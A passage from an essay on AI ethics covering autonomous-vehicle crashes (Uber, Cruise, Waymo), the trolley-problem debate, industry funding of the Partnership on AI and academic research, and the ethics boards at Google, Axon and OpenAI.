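That left the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, who according to the NTSB had been looking at a television programme on her phone. She looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, for weak supervision of its operators and for doing too little about people's tendency to stop paying attention to automation that usually works. Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one a few months earlier. It could check recordings of their behaviour but rarely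 did, and its self-driving division had no safety manager or formal safety plan. The investigators added that Herzberg had crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and that Arizona had supervised the testing inadequately.

In the terms of Roff's model, the software's beliefs went wrong well before any choice between lives could have arisen. The road around Herzberg was otherwise clear, so braking in time would have endangered nobody. If anything, Uber's mistake came earlier than the couple of seconds the engineer mentioned.

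The problem with the operator was foreseeable, and the literature that trolley cases dominated included warnings about it. Martinho and colleagues cite a 2017 paper by Mica Endsley on the "automation conundrum": as a system becomes more reliable, the person supervising it pays less attention and is less able to take over. That same year, the German commission also worried about abrupt handovers.

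### Cruise and Waymo

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and pulled the car towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. Cruise later published a technical review in which the engineering consultancy Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have realised that something had happened and would not have carried on without checking.

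The first part of the Cruise accident involved harm that was difficult to avoid, but nobody had to choose between victims. The second part came from a routine manoeuvre for clearing the road after a minor crash. The German commission's Rule 19 had required cars to enter a "safe condition" by themselves in an emergency, and its members thought the term needed an agreed definition. The accident shows why, since pulling over is usually safe but was dangerous in this case.

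Cruise staff tried to show officials the full video the next day, but connection problems interfered, and the staff did not tell them about the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks later. A law firm that Cruise hired blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, and found no proof of deliberate deception. In November 2024, however, Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report, and paid a $500,000 fine. A company can keep a failure off a regulator's agenda by leaving it out of its reports. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service the following month.

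Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, has a much better record. The company says its cars are involved in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. But on 11 November 2026 California barred them from freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries, and paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. It has also recalled its software several times to correct faults.

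These facts are compatible because a count of injury crashes leaves out a car that enters a closed road and hits nobody, although a worker might have been standing there. A low average can also hide a situation that the software handles badly. Lundgren's question about measuring safety is how much weight to give each kind of evidence, and it now applies to a service that gives more than half a million rides a week.

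| Event | Cause | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018 | Unstable classification, no allowance for jaywalkers, delayed braking, Volvo's braking disabled | Mundane: design |
| Uber, 2018 | Inattentive lone operator, rare checks, no safety plan | Mundane: staffing and management |
| Cruise, 2023 | Misread collision followed by an automatic pullover | Mundane: design and testing |
| Cruise, 2023 | Incomplete account to regulators | Mundane: management |
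| Waymo, 2026 | Cars entered a construction closure | Mundane: design and testing |

None of the causes in the table is a dilemma, but some of the design decisions were still moral ones. Uber decided how long its cars would delay braking, which traded the danger of braking late against the danger and discomfort of braking unnecessarily. Three companies are a small sample, and investigators might not notice a real dilemma if one occurred, as Awad and colleagues say of crashes with human drivers. But the serious failures so far look like the ones Himmelreich and Roff wanted people to discuss.

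### Who put the trolley on the agenda

There is good evidence that dilemmas dominated one part of the debate, but only weak evidence that they displaced work on ordinary failures. Many of the articles that Martinho and colleagues counted were essays by people who probably would not have been testing pedestrian detection instead. Attention to dilemmas may therefore have added to total attention, as in the first of the two guesses in the earlier worked example. Himmelreich's engineers were discussing crosswalks while the public discussed trolley problems. The NTSB blamed Uber's crash on the company's management and the vehicle's operator, and did not suggest that a preoccupation with ethics had played a part.

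Debate about the trolley problem could more plausibly have contributed to Arizona's weak oversight, because a state agency has limited staff. But the state had a simpler reason to regulate Uber lightly, since its governor had publicly welcomed the company's test cars in 2016, after California objected to them. The trolley problem most plausibly displaced other work within academic ethics, where a philosopher who writes another paper on trolleys has less time for one on safety thresholds. Even there, Himmelreich, Roff and Lundgren used the problem's popularity to draw attention to mundane subjects.

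Academics compared self-driving car crashes to the trolley problem years before most newspapers noticed the comparison. The press then made it famous, helped greatly by a website that was easy to play with and share. In Justice Everywhere's interview *On the Ethics of Self-Driving Cars*, Himmelreich says that philosophers were often "following the agenda set by public discussion", so the influence seems to have gone both ways. Industry contributed less than academics or the press. Audi's chief executive raised the dilemma in a speech and Mercedes got into the debate by mistake, but most companies avoided it.

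Companies may still have benefited from a debate they did not start. The usual dilemma flatters the technology by assuming a car that correctly identifies everyone around it and carries out its decision perfectly. In the Tempe crash, the software alternated between classifying what it had detected as a vehicle and as a bicycle. Another version of the question suits the industry better. In 2025 an interviewer asked Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, whether society would accept a death caused by a robot, and she said she thought it would. Streetsblog USA's *The False 'Trolley Problem' At the Heart of the Autonomous Vehicle Debate* objects that this treats some deaths as necessary to prevent others, when a city could avoid the choice by building a protected cycle lane.

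## The Partnership on AI and company funding of AI ethics research

Car makers mostly kept out of the public debate about trolley problems, but technology companies were far more involved in AI ethics as a whole. They founded one of the field's main organisations and paid many of its academics. In 2016 Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft created the Partnership on AI, a non-profit through which companies, universities and campaign groups try to agree on good practice. Its critics complain that it favoured problems engineers could fix, such as biased data, over the question of whether governments should ban some uses of AI. They seldom accuse it of promoting vivid dilemmas.

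### Money and seats

Companies supplied 53 per cent of the Partnership's revenue in 2025 and philanthropy supplied the rest, according to its *PAI annual report 2025* (2026). Some corporate partners, such as Mastercard and JPMorganChase, mainly use AI rather than sell it, so firms that sell AI may well provide less than half of the money. The Partnership still counts as industry-hosted because firms that sell AI convened it.

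The Partnership on AI's budget is tiny by its founders' standards. Its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2026) lists revenue of about $9.0 million and spending of about $8.4 million for 2024, after a shortfall of about $1.5 million the year before. In May 2026, it received $500,000 from Humanity AI, a group of foundations that plans to spend $500 million over five years (Partnership on AI, 2026). That grant would cover about three weeks of the Partnership's spending at its 2024 rate.

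Several rules are meant to stop donors from steering the work. According to Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance*, companies do not earmark their main donations for particular programmes, and the board must have equal numbers of directors from non-profits and companies. Directors approve the overall research strategy and decide who may join, but they have no say in a project's conclusions.

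These rules protect the findings better than they protect the choice of topics. Tobacco industry lawyers picked individual research projects, which the Partnership's directors are not supposed to do. But company directors help approve the strategy behind the projects. Company and non-profit directors are equal in number, so a strategy would struggle to pass if every director on either side opposed it.

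The rule on earmarking also leaves room for exceptions. In December 2024 Partnership on AI (2024) announced a gift from Microsoft to pay for a panel of experts that would, among other things, inform the Partnership's "agenda-setting". The panel launched the following October as the SAIGE Council. Its 13 members included one employee of Microsoft and one of OpenAI, and most of the others were academics. Although Microsoft paid for advice on what the Partnership should study, there is no sign that this produced an agenda in its favour. The council's subjects include labour and the environmental impact of AI, and the latter is an awkward topic for a company that runs large data centres.

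### What the Partnership works on

The Partnership on AI's *Progress Through Partnership* lists the subjects of its first working groups, in 2018: fairness and accountability, safety-critical AI, labour and the economy, and the effects of AI on society. In 2020 the Partnership launched a database of AI failures, which has more than 1,000 reports. In 2021 it published guidance on contracting workers to label training data, a group that an industry forum might easily have ignored. Google DeepMind adopted these recommendations in 2022. In 2023 the Partnership added a framework for synthetic media, such as deepfakes, and guidance on releasing foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT.

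Most of this concerns mundane systemic failures, so the Partnership is a poor example of a forum that draws attention away from ordinary harms and towards dramatic ones. It has also published findings unflattering to its funders. For a 2026 report, it examined 13 developers of foundation models, including all five of the Partnership's founders. According to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026), the main findings were that several leading organisations are working out what to disclose and how, the rest are slow to disclose anything, and the public data do not show how common harms and serious incidents are.

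By July 2026 the Partnership had more than 150 partners. Partnership on AI reported that a research director from the BBC had replaced one from Apple as chair of the board. Partnership on AI (2026) also announced a "Progress Hub", where organisations will record their work on responsible AI, and an annual report to assess the results. The hub will open to the public in spring 2027. The Partnership calls the report independent, but its partners will help guide the method and some are helping to pay for the work. Organisations will supply their own entries to the hub, so it could easily miss failures they prefer not to disclose.

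### Why Access Now left

Access Now, a digital rights organisation, joined the Partnership in 2019 and resigned in October 2020. In its resignation letter, Access Now wrote that civil society's role was shrinking and that it had seen no sign that the Partnership changed companies' attitudes or got them to consult civil society systematically. It also found members' joint publications of little use because their views differed so much. Access Now wanted a complete ban on facial recognition and other biometric technology that enables mass surveillance, and had concluded that the Partnership's publications could never match that position.

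Terah Lyons, then the Partnership's executive director, responded in VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI* that changing industry practice took time and that the Partnership had been running programmes for only two years. She pointed out that Facebook and Microsoft had taken part in a deepfake detection competition, and said that work on fairness had influenced other companies, which she declined to name. The Partnership had published an educational guide on facial recognition but had not taken a position. Lyons said that it decided case by case where it could have the most effect.

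Her point about time was fair, and DeepMind's later adoption of the labelling guidance supports it. But outsiders could not check the unnamed examples. VentureBeat noted that the Partnership also rarely revealed which members had contributed to its policy papers, so readers could not tell whose objections had shaped them.

The dispute was more about remedies than topics, since the guide had put facial recognition on the Partnership's agenda. Three members, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, had led or supported bans, while Amazon and Microsoft were among the best-known sellers of the technology. An organisation that seeks agreement among all these members will rarely recommend a ban, whatever its members intend. The Partnership came closer to omitting a topic when it came to the companies' own power. Lyons confirmed that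 it had produced no research on how AI concentrates power in technology companies. A congressional subcommittee had just concluded that Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google, all funders of the Partnership, were monopolies. The Partnership did have a new project on sharing wealth and power more equally.

Partnership on AI's *Annual Report 2025* still lists the ACLU as a partner, but not Amnesty or the Electronic Frontier Foundation. Those two may have left for their own reasons. But if groups that want bans tend to leave, the remaining members can agree more easily and are even less likely to bring up a ban.

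### Ochigame's argument

In *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (The Intercept, 2019), Rodrigo Ochigame made the broader accusation that talk of "ethical AI" served a Silicon Valley effort to avoid legally enforceable limits on controversial technologies. Ochigame had worked for 14 months as a graduate researcher in the AI ethics group of MIT Media Lab director Joichi Ito, and left after Ito admitted taking money from the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein.

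Ochigame distinguishes three possibilities for any technology:

1. No legal regulation, so that firms follow ethical principles only if they choose to.
2. Moderate regulation, which encourages or requires technical adjustments that do little harm to profits.
3. Restrictive regulation, which curbs or bans the technology.

On this account, companies tolerate voluntary principles or moderate rules but oppose bans. Large firms may even prefer moderate rules to none, because they can afford the staff to comply. In 2019 San Francisco, Oakland, Berkeley and Somerville banned facial recognition, while Microsoft lobbied, notably in Washington state, for laws that would require adjustments such as tests for bias. Research on making the software fairer helps the case for moderate rules, because it implies that fair facial recognition is possible and worth having.

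The best evidence in the essay concerns a California bill that would abolish cash bail and expand the use of software that estimates the risk of releasing someone before trial. In November 2018 the Partnership asked its academic members to contribute to a statement on the bill. Ochigame and several colleagues at the Media Lab, which was a member, had concluded from their research that courts should not use such software at all. The Partnership's draft listed minimum requirements for using it responsibly. A colleague complained in an email that this treated the issue as a technical one that better data could solve. After criticism, the Partnership added that many experts thought no one should be detained on a risk score alone, without an individual hearing.

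Ito privately agreed with some of this. He told a hedge fund billionaire that the Partnership's members "water down stuff we try to say". He and Mustafa Suleyman, the Partnership's founding co-chair, also discussed how the promotion of AI ethics had become "whitewashing". Ochigame and the others urged Ito to leave the Partnership, but the Media Lab stayed. Ito and Suleyman did not respond to The Intercept, and Microsoft declined to comment.

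The Partnership's later conduct answers part of the criticism. In 2020 it publicly opposed PATTERN, a risk tool the federal Bureau of Prisons was using to decide whom to release early during the pandemic. Ochigame had already suggested that such opposition might be easy because none of the Partnership's large corporate members sold pretrial risk tools, whereas all five founders were in the facial recognition market. The Partnership's later positions fit that explanation, since it opposed a risk tool and stayed neutral on facial recognition. But two cases are weak evidence that members' products shaped its positions, and a rule of seeking consensus would produce the same result even if no one were protecting a product.

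There is good evidence that the Partnership's draft leaned towards technical fixes in California. The evidence that "ethical AI" as a whole was a lobbying strategy is much weaker. It is mostly the timing of company announcements, the flow of money and a few private conversations. In one of those conversations, Ito said that Suleyman had meant the Partnership to be more substantive. The essay says that most well-funded work on ethical AI suits the industry, but it gives no count. Four cities passed their bans while the talk of ethics was at its height, so that talk clearly did not keep bans off the agenda everywhere.

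### Counting the ties

Abdalla and Abdalla (2021), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, tried to measure how much company money reaches the field. The title alludes to Project Whitecoat, a tobacco industry scheme to recruit sympathetic scientists. The study covered 267 computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley and recorded whether each had ever received an award or grant from any of 14 technology companies. A broader count also included money for graduate study and any past job with a company, even an internship. Many professors could not be classified because they published too little about their funding.

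| | Yes | No | Unknown | Yes, as a share of known cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct funding: all professors | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% |
| Direct funding: work on AI | 48 | 35 | 52 | 58% |
| Direct funding: at least one AI ethics paper | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% |
| Any financial tie: all professors | 125 | 23 | 119 | 84% |
| Any financial tie: work on AI | 75 | 10 | 50 | 88% |
| Any financial tie: at least one AI ethics paper | 32 | 1 | 16 | 97% |

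The 97 per cent figure leaves out the 16 people whose ties are unknown. If none of them had a tie, the share would fall to 65 per cent. The true share of professors with an ethics paper who had direct funding could be anywhere from 39 to 71 per cent. These professors were no more likely to have direct funding than AI professors in general, so the companies do not seem to have singled out ethics. They were paying for AI research, which people who write about ethics in computer science departments often do too. A single paper since 2015 was enough to put someone in the ethics group, so some of its members are ethicists only in a loose sense.

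Abdalla and Abdalla also examined workshops on ethics or fairness at NeurIPS, the leading machine learning conference, from 2015 to 2019. All but one had at least one organiser who worked, or had recently worked, for a large technology company. The exception was a workshop on AI in financial services, which featured the heads of AI at four big banks. Organisers choose the speakers and topics, so this result is more direct evidence about agenda-setting than the faculty figures are. But a workshop counted even if only one organiser had a company tie, and that person may have had little influence over the programme.

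### How far the tobacco comparison goes

Abdalla and Abdalla say they chose tobacco as a comparison because it has a rich historical literature and because its bad reputation might make readers think harder about conflicts of interest. They wanted that effect because colleagues who read early versions had insisted that peer review was protection enough. They accept that the comparison is imperfect because most people think technology companies have done more good than harm, and the damage from a recommendation algorithm is harder to prove than a death from smoking. They say they cannot show any intent to manipulate academics, since no lawsuit has forced technology companies to open their files.

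Besides the missing memos, the Grey Hoodie study has no equivalent of Bero's comparison between symposium papers and journal articles. It counts who took money but does not test whether those people chose different questions or reached gentler conclusions than those who took none. Funding ties on this scale gave companies plenty of opportunity to influence the research, which is a good reason to look for an effect.

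The evidence is mixed. Reuters reported in 2020 that Google had told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in some papers and to consult its policy and public relations staff on sensitive topics. This is the closest parallel with tobacco in the study, though it concerns Google's own employees rather than professors with grants. But company researchers have also produced damaging findings. Abdalla and Abdalla cite a report in The Verge that Facebook ignored its own research showing that its algorithms divided users. Such research may change nothing if managers can ignore it and keep it private, but it shows that a company salary does not dictate the result. Mohamed Abdalla himself had interned at Google, so he would have counted as having a tie by the study's broader measure.

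### Munich and the research agenda

In January 2019 Facebook gave $7.5 million to create an AI ethics institute in Munich, directed by Christoph Lütge, the critic of trolley problems in Audi's study. His work on how driverless cars should distribute risk is useful, but it is a poor test of the institute's independence because Facebook does not sell cars and had no obvious reason to discourage it. Research on how Facebook's own products affect elections or teenagers would be a much better test.

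A sponsor can affect the agenda without asking for anything, because researchers know what it is likely to fund. Abdalla and Abdalla therefore suggest separating AI ethics from computer science departments and reserving company money for technical problems. This separation would have a serious drawback, since ethicists who lose touch with engineers may propose things nobody can build or miss harms only an engineer would notice.

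Separation from company funding might not be enough. Researchers who take no company money still spend much of their time on problems the industry created, for example by measuring bias in released products. Public bodies and foundations then direct their grants to the same problems. Each project may be worthwhile, but together they leave fewer people to ask whether a welfare office should use predictive software at all, or what the families it assesses would want instead. This displacement is plausible because grant money and researchers' time are limited. But nobody seems to have estimated what researchers would have studied otherwise, and some of those who measured bias might never have worked on poverty or power.

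Recent figures are scarce. Nobody seems to have repeated the Grey Hoodie count for 2025 or 2026, and the available evidence, mostly single announcements, does not show what share of the field's money now comes from companies. In February 2025, for instance, Microsoft and the Emirati technology group G42 launched a foundation for responsible AI. W.Media's *G42 and Microsoft launch Responsible AI Foundation* (2025) reports that the foundation's research will include safety methods and ways to reduce bias. AI companies also contribute to a fund for safety research through the Frontier Model Forum.

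### Ethics washing and ethics bashing

Critics who accuse a firm of ethics washing are questioning both its motives and its conduct, and they usually have better evidence about its motives. Access Now's complaint that companies' attitudes had not changed supports the accusation about conduct, though it comes from one member after one year. DeepMind's adoption of the data labelling guidance is evidence against that accusation, if the company follows the guidance.

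The legal scholar Elettra Bietti warned in 2020 against an overreaction she called "ethics bashing". She argued that critics who have seen enough company principles and advisory boards start to treat ethics itself as a public relations exercise, or as a rival to politics and law. They then lose moral philosophy as a way to work out what is wrong with a practice, including setting up a powerless ethics board. Her point holds even if every accusation against the Partnership is true, because a company's misuse of ethics is little reason to doubt the value of moral argument.

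Access Now changed its position somewhat between joining the Partnership and leaving it. When it joined, it wrote in *Artificial intelligence we just became a member of the Partnership on AI* that ethical principles were a first step and that binding safeguards had to follow. In its resignation letter a year later, it preferred human rights and "red lines" to an "ethics" approach. If Bietti is right, that is a false choice, because the case for banning mass surveillance is itself a moral argument.

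## Ethics boards at Google and Axon

A company that appoints its own ethics board has fewer people to please than the Partnership on AI, which has to keep more than a hundred organisations reasonably content. But the board's members or the company's staff may still object in public. This happened at Google in 2019, before its council had met, and at Axon in 2022, after its board had worked with the company for four years.

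### Google's council

On 26 March 2019 Google announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, eight outsiders who would advise it on applying the AI principles it had published the previous year. *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019) lists facial recognition and fairness in machine learning as examples of topics the council would consider. The council was to meet four times that year, starting in April, and Google planned to publish a summary of the discussions.

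The members of Google's board were a privacy economist, an applied mathematician, a machine translation specialist, a researcher in psychology and AI, a former American diplomat, the head of a drone company, the president of a conservative think tank and Luciano Floridi, a philosopher whom Audi had also consulted.

Kent Walker, Google's head of global affairs, said the company wanted to "see what agenda they want to set", referring to the members of its advisory council, ATEAC (Reuters, 2019). But Google had already chosen the first subject. In *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC* (Bryson, 2019), the psychology and AI researcher Joanna Bryson writes that the members were to spend a whole day testing a proposed policy on face recognition. That was at least a quarter of the time Google expected to ask of them. She adds that Google never meant the council to control the company, and that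 it was not an ethics board.

A day on Google's face recognition policy was a good use of an ethics board because the subject was a practical question close to the company's business, rather than a thought experiment like the trolley problem.

### The petition

Most of the protest was about Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Google employees wrote an open letter, reproduced by Gizmodo Australia, calling her "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant" and demanding her removal. By the afternoon of 1 April, 855 employees had signed it, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google's AI ethics council* (2019). The total eventually passed 2,500. Some staff had recently fought Google's own work on military drones, so they also objected to Dyan Gibbens, whose company builds autonomous systems for the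 defence industry.

The privacy economist Alessandro Acquisti withdrew on 30 March, saying only that the council was not "the right forum" for him. On 4 April, nine days after the announcement, Google ended the council because it could not function as intended "in the current environment".

James (2019), in *I Wanted to Help Google Make AI More Responsible*, accused Google of giving in to a "rage mob". She said the hostility reminded her of 1961, when she was one of the first black children at an all-white school in Virginia. She also regretted that the other members had lost the chance to question her about her views. Bryson thought the cancellation would leave people less safe, including the groups the protesters wanted to protect, since Google would presumably keep its face recognition policy without the test.

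### What the row displaced

News reports at the time concentrated on James. Fortune (2019) opened with the demand for her removal, and Axios' *Google ends controversial AI advisory board* (2019) named the choice of James, the Heritage Foundation's president, as a main cause of the outcry. Nobody seems to have counted the reports by subject, so any judgment of how far they neglected other subjects rests on impression.

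Google had set aside a day for its council to discuss face recognition, but cancelled it because of the dispute over membership. This is unusually direct evidence that one issue displaced another, because the council had a fixed number of meetings and Bryson recorded the programme for the first. It is hard to say how much the public lost, since the advice would not have bound Google and outsiders would have seen little of it beyond the company's summary.

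The dispute may also have distracted people from the council's lack of power, but the evidence for this is weaker. The day before the cancellation, Vox argued that the council would have failed anyway. In Vox's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry* (2019), the same writer called membership "an unpaid, toothless position" and doubted that anyone could understand Google's AI work in four meetings. MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council* published advice from 14 people. Three said such a board needed real authority, and one of those three wanted it to be able to refuse projects. In *Tech Giants' Initiatives to Address AI Ethics Concerns Under Scrutiny*, O'Brien and Lerman used the council's collapse to introduce Associated Press readers to the idea of ethics washing.

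An unpaid advisory council would probably have received very little of this scrutiny if no one had objected to its members. The dispute over them seems to have increased attention to the council's weakness, although most of that attention came too late to change its design.

The dispute over membership was also partly about the agenda. The petition listed AI systems that fail to recognise trans people or women of colour, and others that help the police watch people or profile immigrants. The petitioners evidently believed that James would not take such harms seriously. James wrote that she was concerned about reports that Google's search results were biased against conservatives, which Google's announcement had not mentioned. Both sides expected the choice of members to affect which risks the council would discuss, and they were probably right.

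### How Axon's board worked

Axon's board also faced protest by the time it first met on 26 April 2018. Segarra (2018), in *Police Body Cameras Could Get Facial Recognition Technology*, reported that more than 40 civil rights and technology groups had objected in a letter that called real-time face recognition on body cameras "categorically unethical". They wanted the board to review all of Axon's digital products and to give most weight to people from heavily policed communities.

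The *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) prints this letter in full and describes in unusual detail how such a board operates. The board could advise Axon but could not approve or reject a product. Axon picked the first members, and later members needed the board's approval. By 2019 the board had 11 members, including lawyers, computer scientists and former police chiefs. Most of the civil liberties and racial justice advocates Axon invited declined to join, some because of the confidentiality agreements.

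Axon paid members of its ethics board $5,000 a year and another $5,000 for each of two full meetings, though some refused the meeting fee or gave it to charity. It also paid $20,000 towards staffing the board to the Policing Project, a non-profit centre at New York University's law school. The centre's director, Barry Friedman, was a member of the board.

At the first two meetings, Axon's presentations left members little time to talk to each other. Members once learned about a product shortly before they were due to discuss it. After they complained, Axon began sending short videos in advance and scheduling meetings early enough in a product's development for advice to be useful. The Policing Project took over drafting the agendas, in consultation with Axon's staff.

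The board also gave unsolicited advice. In the early meetings, Axon said it could not dictate how police forces used its products. Members replied that the company could design the products to prevent some abuses and to leave records that outsiders could audit. They told Axon that its real customer was the community, not the police department. The board therefore had something close to the power to raise issues on its own initiative, although Axon had no duty to act on its proposals.

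The confidentiality agreements let members discuss a technology only once Axon had made it public, so they could not talk about products Axon dropped before then. This reasonably protected trade secrets, but it means outsiders may not know about some of the board's most successful advice.

The board's own choices also narrowed the agenda. It had time for only a short briefing on Axon's newest Taser and did not deliberate on it, because it had decided to concentrate on AI. The stun guns that police already carried could injure or kill people, yet they got far less of the board's attention than face recognition. Axon said none of its staff were building face recognition into a product at the time. The members seem to have set this priority themselves. The board had AI in its name, and they cited their limited time and expertise.

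### The face recognition report

The first report from Axon's ethics board, in June 2019, concluded that face recognition, meaning software that compares a face with those in a database, was not reliable enough to justify its use on body cameras. The members strongly supported using face detection, which only registers that a face is present, to blur bystanders before police release a recording.

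Axon's ethics board worked through three possible police uses of face recognition: identifying a driver who had forgotten a licence, finding missing people whose families had registered them, and spotting people on a local "most wanted" list. For each use, the board asked what problem the technology would solve, how it might help, what harm it might do and whether a different design could reduce that harm. All three were more complicated than the members had expected. In the driver's case, for instance, they did not know how often the problem arose, and they doubted that asking for consent would be much of a safeguard, since people often feel unable to refuse a police officer.

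The report also objected to general claims that a system is "99% accurate". Lighting, distance and movement affect the result, and a setting that produces fewer false matches will usually miss more true ones. Missing some matches might be acceptable with a wanted list, because a false match could make an officer treat an innocent person as dangerous. The technology also worked less well on women, young people and people of colour.

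Axon accepted the board's main recommendation. Its chief executive, Rick Smith, said the company would not sell face matching on its body cameras "at this time", as Complex reported, and Quartz called the decision an important example for the rest of the industry. The decision was a success for the board, but Axon gave up fairly little, because nobody at the company was working on such a product and a camera's battery could not last through a shift of continuous scanning.

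The civil rights groups had asked for a permanent refusal, on principle, to put face recognition on body cameras. Axon's board instead gave the software's unreliability as its main reason for opposing the product and left open whether such a product could ever be justified, so its case would weaken as the software improved. But the members also warned that even accurate software would make mass surveillance easier, and they wanted legislation and a public decision before any police force adopted it.

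The Axon board called for regulation of the whole industry in its second report, in October 2019, after Axon announced that it intended to sell automatic licence plate readers. Policing Project's *Axon AI Ethics Board* lists a third report, published in February 2021, on the board's work in 2020.

### Drones after Uvalde

The board spent more than a year on another idea, a police drone that could fire a Taser. In spring 2022 it considered a small pilot study in which officers would use the drone only where they might otherwise have fired a gun. Members voted 8 to 4 against the pilot. They also proposed controls in case Axon went ahead, and they had begun writing a public report.

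On 24 May a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Nine days later Smith announced that Axon was developing Taser drones to stop mass shootings. The company would station them in schools and other public places, with cameras streaming live video. According to The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023), the board had never considered using the drones against mass shooters, and Friedman had "begged" Smith not to announce the plan without consulting the board.

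The board immediately criticised the plan in public. On 5 June, as Reuters was reporting that members were about to leave, Axon said it would pause the work. Nine of the 12 members resigned the next day. If the same 12 people had voted on the pilot, at least one member who resigned had supported it, so the objection was not simply to arming drones.

In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), the nine members wrote that Axon had broken its commitment to consult them and had ignored years of warnings about constant surveillance. They acknowledged that their role was advisory and that Axon had rejected their advice before. They also thought the drones had no realistic chance of stopping mass shootings and were "only distracting society from real solutions".

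That last complaint is a charge of displacement, this time made by the ethics board against the company. School shootings are an especially vivid risk, and Smith had already promoted the idea with a similar scene in a 2019 book, in which a drone stops a fictional attack on a daycare centre. The announcement shifted the discussion from whether a drone could replace some police gunfire to whether anyone would refuse to protect children. However, there is no evidence that it drew attention or money away from other ways of preventing shootings, and Axon paused the project within days.

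In MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022), Smith replied that he had wanted to start a public conversation. He had been "catastrophically disappointed" that the police at Uvalde waited more than an hour to confront the gunman. He thought it unfortunate that members had left before Axon could hear or answer their technical questions. Friedman answered that Axon would need at least a couple of years to produce such a drone, so it had plenty of time to consult the board first.

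### What resignation could do

Because Axon's board members resigned together and explained why, newspapers could report on the board as well as the drone. Barrett (2022), in *The CEO behind Taser proposed installing shock-drones to stop school shootings*, put the resignations in the headline. Acquisti's withdrawal from Google's council also made news, but he had attended no meetings and had little to reveal. Axon's members could tell the public about the 8–4 vote, the narrower pilot and the consultation that had not taken place.

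| | Google's council | Axon's board |
|---|---|---|
| Working life | Nine days, no meetings | April 2018 to June 2022 |
| Choice of members | Google | Axon at first, with later members ratified by the board |
| Pay | None | Up to $15,000 a year each |
| Agenda | Google planned the first meeting | Drafted by the Policing Project with Axon's staff |
| Published work | None; Google had planned a summary | Three reports |
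| Power over products | None | None |

Axon's board had more influence than Google's, though both had equally little formal power over products, because it saw plans early, when they were easy to change, and could publish its advice and ask for a public reply. Its members also said they had persuaded Axon to withdraw a tool for collecting data from social media. The chance that they would leave presumably gave Axon another reason to listen, though nobody outside the company can tell how much that mattered before 2022.

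None of this helped once Smith decided to go ahead without the board. Axon had promised to consult the members, but they could not enforce that promise. Their report on the drones was unfinished, so the public heard the company's version first. The effect of the resignations is also hard to separate from that of the wider outcry. EFF (2022), a digital rights group with a staff member on the board, thanked both the board and the people who had protested on social media.

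The members who resigned also lost their early view of Axon's plans. In September 2022 the company set up an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council of academics and community leaders, under an Axon executive vice president, to advise on "a limited number of products per year". A year later, The Markup could find no public reports from the new council and no copy of its operating principles. Axon had also apparently removed the old board's reports from its website, though the Policing Project kept copies on its own site.

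Former members of Axon's ethics board published their report on Taser drones in January 2023. They recommended that a human always make the decision to fire and that local lawmakers be required to approve the drones. That April, Axon said it still saw opportunities for robots with "less-lethal" weapons, and in July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian company that makes drones for the military and the police. Axon told The Markup that the Taser drone was at an early stage and not for sale.

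The limit on face recognition did not last either. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began a trial of Axon body cameras with software that looked for about 7,000 people on a watch list. The old board had discussed a similar use in 2019, but for a small number of wanted people. Officers did not receive the matches on the street, and staff reviewed them later. Smith described the trial as early field research, not a product launch. Friedman told the Associated Press that Axon was moving ahead without enough public debate or expert vetting. Axon's market in Canada was also growing. Azizi Kashi (2026) reported in *U.S.-based companies lobby police departments across Canada about body cameras* that Axon had won a contract with Toronto without competition in late 2025 and was lobbying the federal government and four provinces about body cameras.

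## OpenAI's well-being council and public forum

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, set up its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI in 2025 to advise it on how its products affect people's mental health. In January 2026, the council's members privately objected to a planned product, and the public learned of their objections from a newspaper. Members of Axon's ethics board had objected just as firmly to the company's armed drones, but most of them resigned and publicly explained why when Axon announced the product. OpenAI also hosts a series of public talks, the OpenAI Forum, whose sessions on teenagers covered some of the same safeguards that the council dealt with.

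### The lawsuits and the inquiry

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, killed himself in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), the family alleges that ChatGPT discussed methods of suicide with him more than 200 times. In September the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, ordered OpenAI and six other companies to explain how they test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children. By March 2026 OpenAI faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths.

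OpenAI described the council publicly on 2 September, a week after the Raines sued. The company wrote in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it had begun convening the experts earlier in the year. If so, the lawsuit may not have prompted the council, though it could easily explain why OpenAI mentioned the council that week. In *Teen Safety is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers*, Vaishnavi J (2025) counted three OpenAI posts about teenagers in two weeks that month, covering parental controls, age prediction and the balance between safety, freedom and privacy.

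### Eight advisers

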